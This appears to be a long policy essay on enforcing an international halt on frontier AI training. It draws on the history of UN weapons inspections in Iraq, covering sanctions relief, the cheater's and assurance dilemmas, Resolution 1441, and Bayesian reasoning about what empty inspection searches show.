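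Slower steps also have a drawback, because each one gives the target reason to start moving things. On the day Israel first attacked, Araghchi informed the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. The agency reminded him to declare any transfers, and it still has no account of where the uranium is. An owner of ten thousand H100s who expected an air strike to follow a round of sanctions could move a thousand of them, enough to finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks. Moving the weights of a partly trained model would be even easier.

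The 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf show that such sites can be hit, but finding out afterwards what a strike had achieved would be harder. Inspectors would have to work out from burnt racks how many chips had been in the building, much as UNSCOM had to count melted munitions, and the fire might destroy the logs of what the chips had been doing. Seizure, which Article XII also permits, would preserve that evidence and let inspectors check serial numbers. But it would need troops on the ground, and so something closer to Boyd's force than to Desert Fox. That might be possible in a small country with hostile neighbours, but not in the United States or China.

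The promise not to retaliate is the part of the article least supported by experience. Iran answered the June 2026 strikes by attacking three other countries. A member under attack would have to accept that the action was "measured" before the council had reviewed it, and if it disagreed, it would consider itself free to respond. The clause could still restrain the member's allies, who might otherwise feel bound to join in. It would do so more reliably if the council ruled within days, but Article XII sets no deadline for the review.

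Relations between the attackers and the inspection agency would also change. Grossi told his board in June 2025 that nuclear facilities should never be attacked, and cited resolutions by the IAEA's members that condemn such attacks. He could therefore go on negotiating with Iran as the head of a body that had opposed the bombing. The head of the AI agency could not, because the agency's council could recommend an attack, its findings could supply the evidence for one, and its certificate would end one. A government deciding whether to admit the agency's inspectors would have good reason to see them as part of the attacking side, as Iraq came to see UNSCOM.

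## Making compliance worth the target's while

Sanctions and air strikes give a government a reason to comply only if compliance would end them. In 1991 the Security Council told Iraq how it could get the oil embargo lifted. By 1998 Saddam Hussein and his advisers had decided that nothing they did would end it.

### The bargain in Resolution 687

Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi oil and other exports would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had carried out its disarmament duties. This was a large reward. The political scientist Reid Pauly reports in *Sanctions with Inspectors* that Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals before it invaded Kuwait. Without oil sales, it could hardly pay for them.

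The embargo had no end date, so lifting it required a Council vote, which any permanent member could veto. Inspectors could report that Iraq had disarmed, but they had no power over the embargo. Britain and the United States wanted complete disarmament first, while France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions in steps as Iraq complied. Paragraph 22 did not provide for gradual easing, so Iraq could do most of what the Council asked and still get no relief.

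American officials then set terms for lifting sanctions that went beyond disarmament. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, called for a change of government in Baghdad. She said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, a position hard to reconcile with a resolution the United States had voted for. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam's government official American policy. The Act came too late to explain why Iraq suspended cooperation that August, but it strengthened a suspicion that Iraqi officials already held.

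In *The Wrong Target*, Mathews (2002) argued that regime change and disarmament conflicted, and called the failure to choose between them the Clinton administration's most damaging foreign policy error. She expected Saddam to give up weapons if he had to do so to stay in power. A government that was trying to overthrow him could not convincingly offer him that deal.

Washington politics made it hard to offer Iraq any reward for complying. Lee Feinstein, who directed policy planning at the State Department, recalled that a hostile Congress would have attacked any drastic easing of sanctions. Rolf Ekeus later said that UNSCOM's biggest problem had been persuading the Iraqis to cooperate, because its strategy depended on sanctions relief that American leaders could not grant for political reasons. As late as September 2002, Clawson (2002) warned in *WMD Inspections in Iraq* that pursuing inspections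 would narrow the debate to what concessions Saddam should get.

Another, better reason for reluctance to lift the embargo was that Iraq might have used the extra income to rearm. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no written plan to revive the weapons programmes after sanctions, but concluded that Saddam's lieutenants knew he wanted to revive them. The Council's safeguard was long-term monitoring, which would have continued after the embargo ended. Nobody knows whether monitors could have kept their access in a richer Iraq that no longer needed anything from the Council.

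### What Saddam and his advisers expected

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American-led forces captured the recordings in 2003. Pauly uses them to trace what Iraq's leaders thought they would gain by complying.

In August 1991, four months after accepting the ceasefire terms, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread". Pauly thinks he was referring to the weapons Iraq had secretly destroyed that summer. If so, the complaint was unreasonable, because Iraq had not yet told the UN about the destruction and governments could not reward a concession they did not know about.

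Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993 in the hope, according to a later CIA assessment, that sanctions would end immediately. When UNSCOM's report of September 1994 dashed that hope, Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait. He told his advisers that he aimed to get sanctions lifted. He counted on France, Russia and China to turn the crisis into sanctions relief, but he backed down without getting it.

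By early 1995 Saddam was accusing the inspectors of reopening settled questions. When Tariq Aziz passed on new queries about missile purchases, Saddam said that a file was not closed if people then went looking for its key. Aziz predicted that once the technical and legal excuses ran out, Washington would refuse relief for political reasons. In May, though, he still wanted to admit the biological weapons programme, because hiding it had left a gap that France and Russia could not defend. Hussein Kamel, three months before he defected, advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons, and suggested asking specialists for another way to account for the 17 tonnes that UNSCOM was asking about. That July Iraq followed both men's advice, admitting the programme but not that it had put agents into weapons.

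Iraq disclosed far more after Kamel's defection, but the embargo stayed. In meetings that winter, one vice-president, Taha Ma'ruf, said paragraph 22 had become a political matter however much Iraq cooperated. Another, Taha Yassin Ramadan, thought the coming American election ruled out relief. Saddam said more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Charles Duelfer recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Aziz later put the choice to him in the same terms.

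In 1998, a week before Iraq shut out the inspectors, Saddam complained that the country had carried out 95 per cent of the resolutions and might spend another ten years on the rest without result. He told his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw".

The recordings are good evidence of what Iraq's leaders expected from Washington, because the men were not speaking for a foreign audience. But few of them would have told Saddam Hussein that his own false declarations had kept the embargo in place, so the recordings are weaker evidence of whether more honesty would have changed US policy.

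### Weak threats and bluffing

Some analysts think the punishment never hurt Iraq's leaders enough. The leaders passed the hardship of sanctions on to ordinary Iraqis, took money from the oil-for-food programme and doubted that the United States would accept casualties. The 1998 recording partly supports this view. Ma'ruf said the Americans would not invade because their reputation was fading after Somalia, and Saddam agreed that a full war was unlikely. However, he expected bombing and told his colleagues to prepare for the worst, so he defied a threat he believed. The 1994 crisis also counts against the theory, since a leader who did not mind sanctions would be unlikely to risk a war to end them.

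Iraq's behaviour in 2002 fits the theory better. Duelfer writes that Saddam first refused to readmit inspectors without an explicit commitment to lift sanctions. Saddam then readmitted them without that commitment when he faced a probable invasion.

Pauly, like Koblentz, found no support in the Iraqi records for another explanation, which became popular after the invasion, when no stockpiles turned up. It holds that Saddam was bluffing, because he wanted Iran, Israel and his enemies at home to think he still had forbidden weapons. A clean report from the inspectors would have ruined the bluff, and Iraq's leaders spent years trying to get one. Saddam did have a motive to bluff, since according to the Iraq Survey Group he believed that such weapons had stopped the coalition from advancing beyond Kuwait in 1991 and had helped to crush the Shia revolt that followed.

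Koblentz's own explanation, that Iraq was protecting Saddam from his enemies, accounts for many of the blocked visits but not for the false declarations.

### The cheater's dilemma

According to *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020), Iraq could not get sanctions lifted by continuing to lie about what it had done, but each new admission also made relief less likely, because it proved that the previous declaration had been false and suggested that the new one might be too.

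Iraqi officials sometimes accepted the demolition of buildings rather than disclose information. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on nuclear weapons, inspectors told Iraq to give better answers about the site's purpose or lose eight buildings. Saddam allowed the demolition. Iraq also hid records of how it had used and destroyed the propellant for its Scud missiles. The records would have helped prove that the propellant was gone, but also revealed that Iraq had secretly made one of the ingredients itself.

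The blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes a similar example from the historian Gudrun Harrer. Iraq had never declared a filament-winding machine, and inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it. If Iraq had admitted to the machine, the inspectors would have asked what else was missing. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Jafar Jafar recalled, "One cover-up led to another."

Braut-Hegghammer also describes what economists call a principal-agent problem inside the Iraqi state. Saddam could order disclosure, but he could not be sure that his subordinates would obey. In August 1995 he told officials to cooperate fully. According to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for one of her seminars, they still acted as if they had something to hide. Many had spent four years hiding things on his orders. An official who now produced a missing file might anger an unpredictable ruler, even with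 permission to release it. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in the lecture *Cheaters Dilemma*, argues that in 2002 and 2003 the government still had far more trouble getting subordinates to cooperate than outsiders realised.

### The assurance dilemma

Pauly puts more of the blame on the governments that made the threats. They had to convince Iraq that they would punish it if it refused, and also that they would stop if it complied. He calls this the assurance dilemma. The two tasks can conflict, because an army massed on the border makes an attack look likely whatever the target does. Pauly rates Iraq's situation in eight periods:

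| Period | Credibility of assurance | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Iraq's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 (Israel bombs the Osirak reactor) | Low | High | Low | Refused |
| 1991 | High | High | High | Made concessions |
| 1991–93 | Medium | High | High | Made concessions |
| 1994 | Low | High | High | Refused |
| 1995 | Medium | High | Medium | Made concessions |
| 1996–98 | Low | High | Medium | Refused |
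| 2002 | Low | Higher | High | Made concessions |
| 2003 | Lower | Higher | Higher | Refused |

In this table, the threat's credibility stays the same between 1991 and 1998, while Iraq's behaviour changes three times. Iraq made concessions when assurance was medium or high and refused when it was low. The exception is 2002, where Pauly concedes that his theory fails, though he notes that by then Iraq had no programme left to give up.

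The pattern is suggestive, but Pauly assigned the ratings himself, partly from the same conversations in which Saddam explained his decisions. He rates assurance as high in 1991, although Saddam complained about the piece of bread that year. He also gives a different reason for the 1995 concessions. After Kamel defected, Iraq's leaders assumed inspectors would learn their secrets anyway, so they lost little by disclosing them. Braut-Hegghammer's account explains those disclosures equally well.

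### Where the two accounts disagree

Pauly builds on Braut-Hegghammer's work and accepts that Iraqi officials were afraid, but he objects that her account alone blames too much on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that before 1995 Iraq's opponents did not understand why it was afraid to admit what it had done, and that afterwards they could not recognise when it was being honest. The CIA later concluded that major concealment had ended in 1995 and that the farm documents were a genuine attempt to tell the truth while saving face. At the time, Western analysts took the documents as evidence that Iraq had been very successful at deception.

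Orders and reports from the years after August 1995 could help historians decide between the two accounts. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, they should show Saddam's government ordering the release of particular files and officials withholding them anyway. Pauly's account implies instead that officials mostly obeyed, and that the leadership itself decided to hold back as it lost hope of relief. In July 1998, for example, Iraqi officials took a document about chemical bombs back from an inspector. If historians could establish who gave that order, they would know whether the government or a nervous subordinate was hiding the document.

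Separating the two causes would require a period when relief was believable and Iraqi officials were still as frightened as ever. There was no such period in the 1990s, so fear and doubt about relief may both have contributed throughout. They call for different remedies. Frightened officials need an amnesty and time to find the records, while a government that doubts the other side's promises needs relief on a schedule.

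### When compliance pays

A simple condition brings these explanations together. Suppose a government would gain *V* from a forbidden activity and would lose *P* if others punished it. They punish it with probability *r* if it refuses to comply, and with probability *c* if it complies. On average, refusal is worth *V* − *rP* and compliance is worth −*cP*. The government should therefore comply when:

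(*r* − *c*) × *P* > *V*

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| *P* | *V* | *r* | *c* | (*r* − *c*) × *P* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 50 | Complies |
| 100 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | Refuses |
| 200 | 30 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | Refuses |

The threat in the second row is stronger than in the first, because refusal brings an expected punishment of 90 instead of 70, but it fails because compliance still brings an expected punishment of 80. Doubling the punishment, as in the third row, is not enough; *P* would have to exceed 300. The coercer could also make the threat work with the original punishment by cutting *c* from 0.8 to just below 0.6.

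People who think the threats were too weak think *r* or *P* was too low. If Saddam was bluffing, *V* included whatever he gained by seeming to be armed. Pauly argues that *c* had risen too close to *r*. Once Iraq believed that the United States would try to overthrow Saddam even if he complied, a stronger threat could do little.

Iraq had already destroyed most of its weapons and was deciding whether to admit that it had made them, so the cheater's dilemma must also compare the risk of punishment for denying past weapons work with the risk for confessing it. Suppose a disarmed state has a 0.6 chance of punishment if it keeps denying its past and a 0.7 chance if it confesses. It will keep denying, even though it has no weapons left to protect. The condition also treats a state as a single decision-maker, but Braut-Hegghammer shows that Iraq was not one.

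### What a state would receive for joining an AI halt

Iraq could in principle have finished complying by destroying its last warhead and proving it, and then claimed its reward. A state under the MIRI drafts would have to refrain from training large models every year, possibly for decades, and could do little on its own to end the moratorium sooner. Any reward would therefore have to come while the state was still complying.

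The draft agreements offer an incentive to comply. Under the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only members could own or operate AI chips in quantity, so members could keep using existing models and outsiders mostly could not. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals for joint laboratories and for sharing AI technology with states that lag behind, which might also appeal to leading states that want larger markets. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect forbidden work even if some countries stayed outside.

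This is better designed than the oil embargo, because members would benefit from the start and would not have to trust a promise about a distant vote. But if algorithms kept improving, even members with perfect records might lose computing they had been allowed to use. The agency would test new models and use the results to revise the limits, and its director-general could tighten some of them immediately. Like Saddam with his closed files, members might suspect that the other side would always find something more to ask for. The agency could reduce that suspicion by publishing the evidence for each change. It would also help that new limits would bind the strongest members, who could not invent a reason to tighten them without restricting themselves.

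### Who decides that a state has complied

One veto in the Security Council could deny Iraq relief. The annotated treaty avoids this problem for Protective Actions, which would have to stop once the treaty's agency certified that the forbidden work had ceased, even if the attacker disagreed. Scher and colleagues require the coalition to certify this instead. If their council had to approve the certificate, either the United States or China could block it under the council's consensus rule.

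Both drafts set conditions for ending Protective Actions, but neither sets any for ending sanctions, which were what Iraq most wanted to escape. An attacker would have to stop bombing a state that had surrendered its chips, but other governments could keep sanctioning it. The drafts also ban using Protective Actions for regime change, but that would not stop a legislature from declaring that the target's government should be removed, as Congress did in 1998.

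The drafters could make sanctions lapse after six months unless the council voted to renew them. Anyone who wanted to punish a compliant state indefinitely would have to keep winning votes. But a cheater's friends could also end sanctions early by blocking renewal. Under the annotated treaty they would have to keep the motion from getting a majority, whereas under Scher and colleagues' version China or the United States could block it alone.

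Neither draft would do much to help a state that wanted to confess. The article on disputes lists penalties for a violation, from closer monitoring to Protective Action, but no lighter treatment for a member that reports its own hidden cluster. That member would face the cheater's dilemma, because confessing would prove its earlier declaration false. The drafts protect officials who report violations, including with asylum, but a new government that discovered a cluster its predecessor had hidden would need a different kind of protection. An amnesty for late declarations in the first year or two would provide it, though it would also let some states delay without penalty.

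### How a halt would end

Both drafts would last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of success in alignment research, an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The annotated treaty sets none, because its drafters thought states could agree to stop more easily than they could agree on what to do next. Any member could block a formal amendment, but a majority of the council could change the training limits.

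Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what members must achieve for the treaty to end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke also compares possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit. Everyone can verify that a fixed date has passed, but its passing is no evidence that AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a more accurate measure, but governments may disagree about whether there has been enough. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about more powerful models, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

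Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would assure a doubtful government that someone had to justify the restrictions by a known date. But the halt might end too early. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the danger substantially and still not be enough.

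A long halt may also become harder to sustain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that both stop advancing their AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get the value of the race. Cheating therefore stops paying when the chance of being caught reaches:

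(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%

At the start of the halt, a secret project by the follower would need twelve months to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than six, because the follower would have more chips. Inspectors would have to find the project sooner, which makes monitoring more expensive. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation last almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the countries from ever agreeing.

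Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A ban on research into better chips, which the MIRI drafts include, should slow the growth in computing. On the other hand, cooperation breaks down in Gan's model even though the inspectors never accuse an innocent country, which means *c* is zero in the compliance condition.

### Leaving early

Under either draft, a state that withdrew would lose its chip-making equipment as well as its large clusters. The drafters say this goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. Finke would cut the notice period from a year to four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. If no outsider could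 catch up, he would give members no right to withdraw.

The drafts' terms stop a state from using its membership to collect chips and then leaving with them. But they also make joining riskier, because a government that came to distrust the council would have to leave without the chips it had brought in. The other members could pay the state for the equipment, which would reduce its loss without letting it resume training.

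### States that fear superintelligence and states that do not

Supporters of a halt can reply that this argument assumes governments want what the halt forbids. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would not want to build it. Its *V* would be negative, say −50 in the earlier example, so it would comply even if *r* and *c* were equal. It would benefit from the halt itself and might need no other reward.

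A government that believed its own superintelligence would destroy it would differ greatly from Iraq, which had no such fear of its weapons. But to comply, it would also have to believe that other countries had stopped. If it expected a rival to build superintelligence anyway, its own restraint would not save it, and it might prefer to try to build a safer version first. It would therefore need confidence in the inspection of other countries more than rewards.

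Governments that are less afraid of an AI catastrophe are harder to predict. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a country's decision to join depends on its chance of winning the race, how much it values winning, and its estimate of the chance of doom. Joining may still make sense for a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and a country that is behind could offer concessions to the one in the lead.

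Whether the leader should race depends heavily on how much it values victory. In a simplified calculation, let a shared halt be worth 1, and let defeat and extinction both be worth 0. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the race doesn't end in extinction. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the value of victory, so the leader should race if it thinks victory is worth more than about 1.4 times as much as the halt. If the chance of extinction is 50 per cent, victory would have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments prefer a halt. That holds if governments consider extinction far worse than defeat, but some might fear defeat by a rival almost as much.

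Governments that expect superintelligence to be controllable and very useful have a large positive *V*. The drafters say they included military action partly to deter such governments. They would be in Iraq's position, and the compliance condition applies to them in full. If *P* is 100 and *V* is 90, the coalition must make punishment almost certain after refusal and almost impossible after compliance.

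The coalition's fear would make that second task difficult. Members who believe that one secret project could kill everyone will be tempted to attack on weak evidence, and some of their targets will be innocent. The more frightened the members are, the higher *c* becomes for any state they suspect. An unconvinced government could foresee this and decide that opening its data centres would not protect it. Persuading that government of the danger would help most, because it would lower *V*. Until then, members could promise that if a suspected state admitted inspectors within the 24-hour limit, they would not attack it over that suspicion before the inspectors had reported. The promise would give an innocent state a reason to admit inspectors, though it would also give a cheater some extra time.

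## Judging an empty search: the inspections of 2002 and 2003 and the war

For almost four years after the bombing of December 1998, Iraq refused to readmit UN weapons inspectors. It gave way when the United States prepared to invade. On 12 September 2002 President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that Iraq must readmit inspectors or face overthrow. He also asked Congress to authorise force, and American troops gathered in the region. Iraq accepted inspectors four days after the speech. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023), a survey of the historians' debate, reports that Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, called this approach "coercive diplomacy". Historians still disagree about whether Bush wanted it to succeed.

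### Iraq's final opportunity

On 8 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)*. The Council declared that Iraq was already in material breach of the ceasefire terms, but offered it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit an accurate, full and complete declaration of its weapons programmes. Inspectors had to start work within 45 days and report to the Council 60 days after that.

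Many of the inspectors' new powers addressed particular disputes of the 1990s.

| Dispute in the 1990s | Rule under Resolution 1441 |
|---|---|
| Presidential sites had their own procedures | Inspectors could enter them like any other site |
| Iraq objected to American staff | The inspection bodies chose their own teams |
| Staff moved or burnt files while inspectors waited | Inspectors could freeze all movement around a site, on the ground and in the air |
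| Few Iraqis came to interviews | Inspectors could interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help relatives leave the country |
| Iraq kept engine parts and took back a document | Inspectors could export anything they collected, and Iraq could not search their bags |

The Council also defined a "further material breach" as false statements or omissions in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate fully. Read literally, the wording suggests that a breach required both. The United Nations press release on the vote treated a false statement or omission as enough by itself. According to the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, the chief inspectors would report any breach, and the Council would meet immediately to consider it. The Council did not specify whether it then had to vote before anyone could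 attack. It only recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences", so governments that disagreed about the use of force could all support the text.

Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages on 7 December. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), the part on biological weapons was essentially a rearranged version of Iraq's 1997 declaration, and the chemical and missile parts relied heavily on declarations from 1996. Most of the new material concerned civilian work and recent missile projects. UNMOVIC concluded that the questions left open in 1999 were still unresolved, mostly because Iraq had supplied no new documents, testimony or physical evidence. Within two weeks of the submission, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, called the omissions another material breach.

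A country with hidden weapons might well have submitted such a declaration, but so might one that had destroyed its weapons and the paperwork in 1991.

### What the inspectors found

Inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives totals for their work.

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
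| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites that no inspector had visited before | 88 | 27 |

UNMOVIC did this with a small staff. At the end of February it had 202 people in Iraq, 84 of them inspectors. Almost all were UN employees, apart from aircrew and some staff lent by New Zealand and Switzerland, so UNMOVIC depended much less than UNSCOM had on experts paid by their governments. Its teams arrived without notice, and Iraq almost always let them in promptly. UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence that Iraq had known in advance where they were going.

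| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Al Samoud 2 missiles | Iraq declared them. Inspectors ruled them illegal and supervised the destruction of 72 |
| Volga missile engines | Inspectors found 231 illegal engines |
| Chemical warheads for 122 mm rockets | Inspectors found 14 and Iraq reported four more, all empty |
| Mustard gas shells | Inspectors destroyed 14 that UNSCOM had found in 1997 |
| Ingredient for mustard gas | Inspectors found and destroyed a litre or less |
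| R-400 biological bombs | Excavations by 2003 had accounted for 128 of the 157 that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991 |
| Mobile weapons laboratories | Inspectors found none |

The missiles were the only substantial violation. Iraq had reported 13 test flights beyond the 150 km limit, by as much as 33 km, but argued that the missile was legal. An international panel disagreed, and on 21 February UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Two weeks later, Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's head, told the Council that the weapons being destroyed were significant.

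The IAEA (2003) gave the figure of 72 in its daily statement of 17 March. In June, Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that Iraq had destroyed 50 of its 75 deployed missiles. The figure of 72 probably includes undeployed missiles, such as those used for training. Half the declared warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

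None of the first 28 people whom UNMOVIC invited to interviews would talk without an Iraqi official present. By March, inspectors had asked for 54 private interviews and held 14. Iraq also supplied the names of people who had taken part in the secret destruction of 1991, but the inspectors left before they could speak to more than a handful.

### What Blix and ElBaradei told the Council

On 27 January Blix reported that Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted that it had to disarm. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was more optimistic and asked for a few more months to settle the nuclear question.

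Both men were more positive on 7 March. In *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix (2003) said that access had been much easier than in the 1990s, perhaps because of "the strong outside pressure". He said Iraq had become much more active since the end of January, but after three or four months he could not call this the "immediate" cooperation that Resolution 1441 required. He told the Council that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, not weeks or years, even if Iraq helped and the pressure continued, and that permanent monitoring would follow.

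ElBaradei said the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American officials had cited Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, and reports that it had sought uranium from Niger. ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents about Niger were forgeries.

### An army that could not wait

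Blix needed the threat of invasion to last for months, but the United States could not easily keep its troops waiting that long. Around 100,000 of them had arrived in Kuwait by mid-February, according to the political scientist William Spaniel. Soldiers need relief, neighbouring governments tire of hosting them, and Iraq's summer heat makes it much harder to fight in protective suits. Sending the troops home would have removed the pressure that Blix thought had made Iraq admit the inspectors, and Bush would have appeared to back down.

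Cirincione and colleagues reported in January that some observers thought the mobilisation could no longer be reversed, like the one before the First World War. They did not endorse that view, and quoted an American official who thought war had become less likely. The Carnegie Endowment had proposed a military force that would get inspectors into any site, escorting them where necessary. The army that gathered in Kuwait escorted no inspectors and could only threaten to invade.

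In late February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed another resolution. The draft, which CBS News published, relied on Resolution 1441's definition of further material breach. France and Russia opposed it, and the sponsors withdrew it on 17 March without a vote. The three countries argued instead that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave the country, the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

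### What the Iraq Survey Group concluded

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could visit any site, question captured officials and read seized papers. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed making them. Saddam had ended the nuclear programme that same year, and the group found no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1990s. The group found some old chemical munitions and plans for missiles that would have exceeded the range limit.

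Iraq's central claim in 2002, that it had no such weapons, was therefore true or very nearly true. But Saddam still hoped to revive the programmes once sanctions ended, so an inspector who correctly reported in March 2003 that Iraq had no such weapons could not have promised that it would never make any.

### Proving an absence

Because Iraq no longer had the weapons, it could only show inspectors that it had destroyed them, and for that it needed records, witnesses or remains. The Council's resolutions made Iraq responsible for producing this evidence. Blix agreed, and thought that without it other governments could not be confident that the programmes were over.

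In Arms Control Today's *An Interview With Hans Blix*, from June 2003, Blix said that the missing evidence had been a reason not to lift sanctions, but that he had explicitly warned against equating "not accounted for" with "existing". Both sides could accept that Iraq had failed to prove its case and still disagree about whether it had weapons. Sanctions and monitoring are reasonable responses to that doubt, but an invasion to remove weapons makes sense only if the weapons exist.

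American officials turned gaps in the accounts into estimates of what Iraq might have. Iraq's admissions since 1995 had explained most of the missing growth medium, but UNSCOM still could not account for at least 2,160 kg. In December 2002 the State Department said this was enough to make 26,000 litres of anthrax, three times what Iraq had declared. That figure is the most anthrax Iraq could have made if the medium existed and all of it was used for anthrax, not an estimate of how much Iraq had. According to Cirincione and colleagues, most if not all of the allegations in official American statements came from inspectors' reports of 1991 to 1998. Many of them listed items that inspectors had failed to account for, and the passage of time alone could not resolve those gaps.

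Blix came close to asserting that Iraq still had anthrax, but after reviewing the evidence with his scientists he decided it was not compelling. Iraq offered to measure how much anthrax it had poured into the ground in 1991. Even with a perfect measurement, inspectors would still have needed to know how much Iraq had produced, and Iraq said it had destroyed those records. The bombs were easier to check because people could dig up and count their fragments, but counting destroyed bombs could not establish how many Iraq had built.

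Obstruction was also weak evidence of guilt. A refusal suggests guilt only if guilty governments refuse more often than innocent ones. Blix recalled that Iraq once argued over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty. He suspected that pride explained some of this behaviour.

### How much an empty search should change a belief

Inspectors can still learn something when they find nothing. How much they learn depends on how likely the search was to find a weapon if one was there. Suppose an official starts with a belief *h* that Iraq has a hidden programme, and each search would find it with probability *d*. If *n* independent searches find nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

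*h*(1 − *d*)^*n* / [*h*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *h*)]

Take an official who is 80 per cent sure of a hidden programme and thinks that each search has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that five searches would all miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The official's belief should then fall to:

(0.8 × 0.17) / (0.8 × 0.17 + 0.2) ≈ 40%

A colleague who thinks Iraq hides things so well that each search has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the programme would expect five searches to miss it 77 per cent of the time. The colleague's belief that the programme exists would fall only from 80 to about 76 per cent. Both officials have reasoned correctly from the same empty searches, yet they now disagree much more than before. To resolve the disagreement, they would have to argue about how good the searches were rather than about the results.

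How low the belief has to fall depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose an attack would do harm *A*, whether or not the target has a programme, and leaving a real programme alone would do harm *H*. If an attack would certainly end the programme, it is worthwhile when the probability of a programme exceeds *A*/*H*. The table gives the number of empty searches needed to bring an 80 per cent belief below that threshold.

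| Cost of leaving a real programme alone | Probability that justifies attack | Searches needed at 30% each | Searches needed at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the cost of an attack | 50% | 4 | 28 |
| 10 times | 10% | 11 | 70 |
| 100 times | 1% | 17 | 117 |

By these figures UNMOVIC's 731 inspections should have convinced almost anyone, but they were not independent of one another. Many were repeat visits, and if Iraq had buried its weapons at an unknown site, every visit to a known factory would have missed them. Suppose the first official thinks there is an even chance that a hidden programme would be somewhere inspectors would never look. Five empty searches then reduce the 80 per cent belief only to 70 per cent, and more searches of the same kind could never bring it below two-thirds. Empty searches of different places, or with different methods, would lower it further.

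Inspectors were more likely to find some weapons programmes than others. To make a nuclear bomb, Iraq would have needed large plants to produce the uranium or plutonium, unless it bought the material abroad. In December 2002, the IAEA (2003) collected 91 samples in a survey of Iraq's main waterways, and its instruments could detect even the radioactive materials that Iraq was legally using in medicine. The survey had a good chance of detecting a large nuclear programme. An anthrax laboratory could fit in one building, so failing to find one was much weaker evidence that none existed.

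The inspectors also tested the intelligence behind the 80 per cent belief. Blix said that they had visited many sites suggested by intelligence agencies and found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. If those tips were the best the agencies had, officials should have trusted the agencies' other claims less as well. UNMOVIC had also found no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the inspectors were going, which weakened the alternative explanation that Iraq had moved everything in time.

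### Whether inspections could have prevented the war

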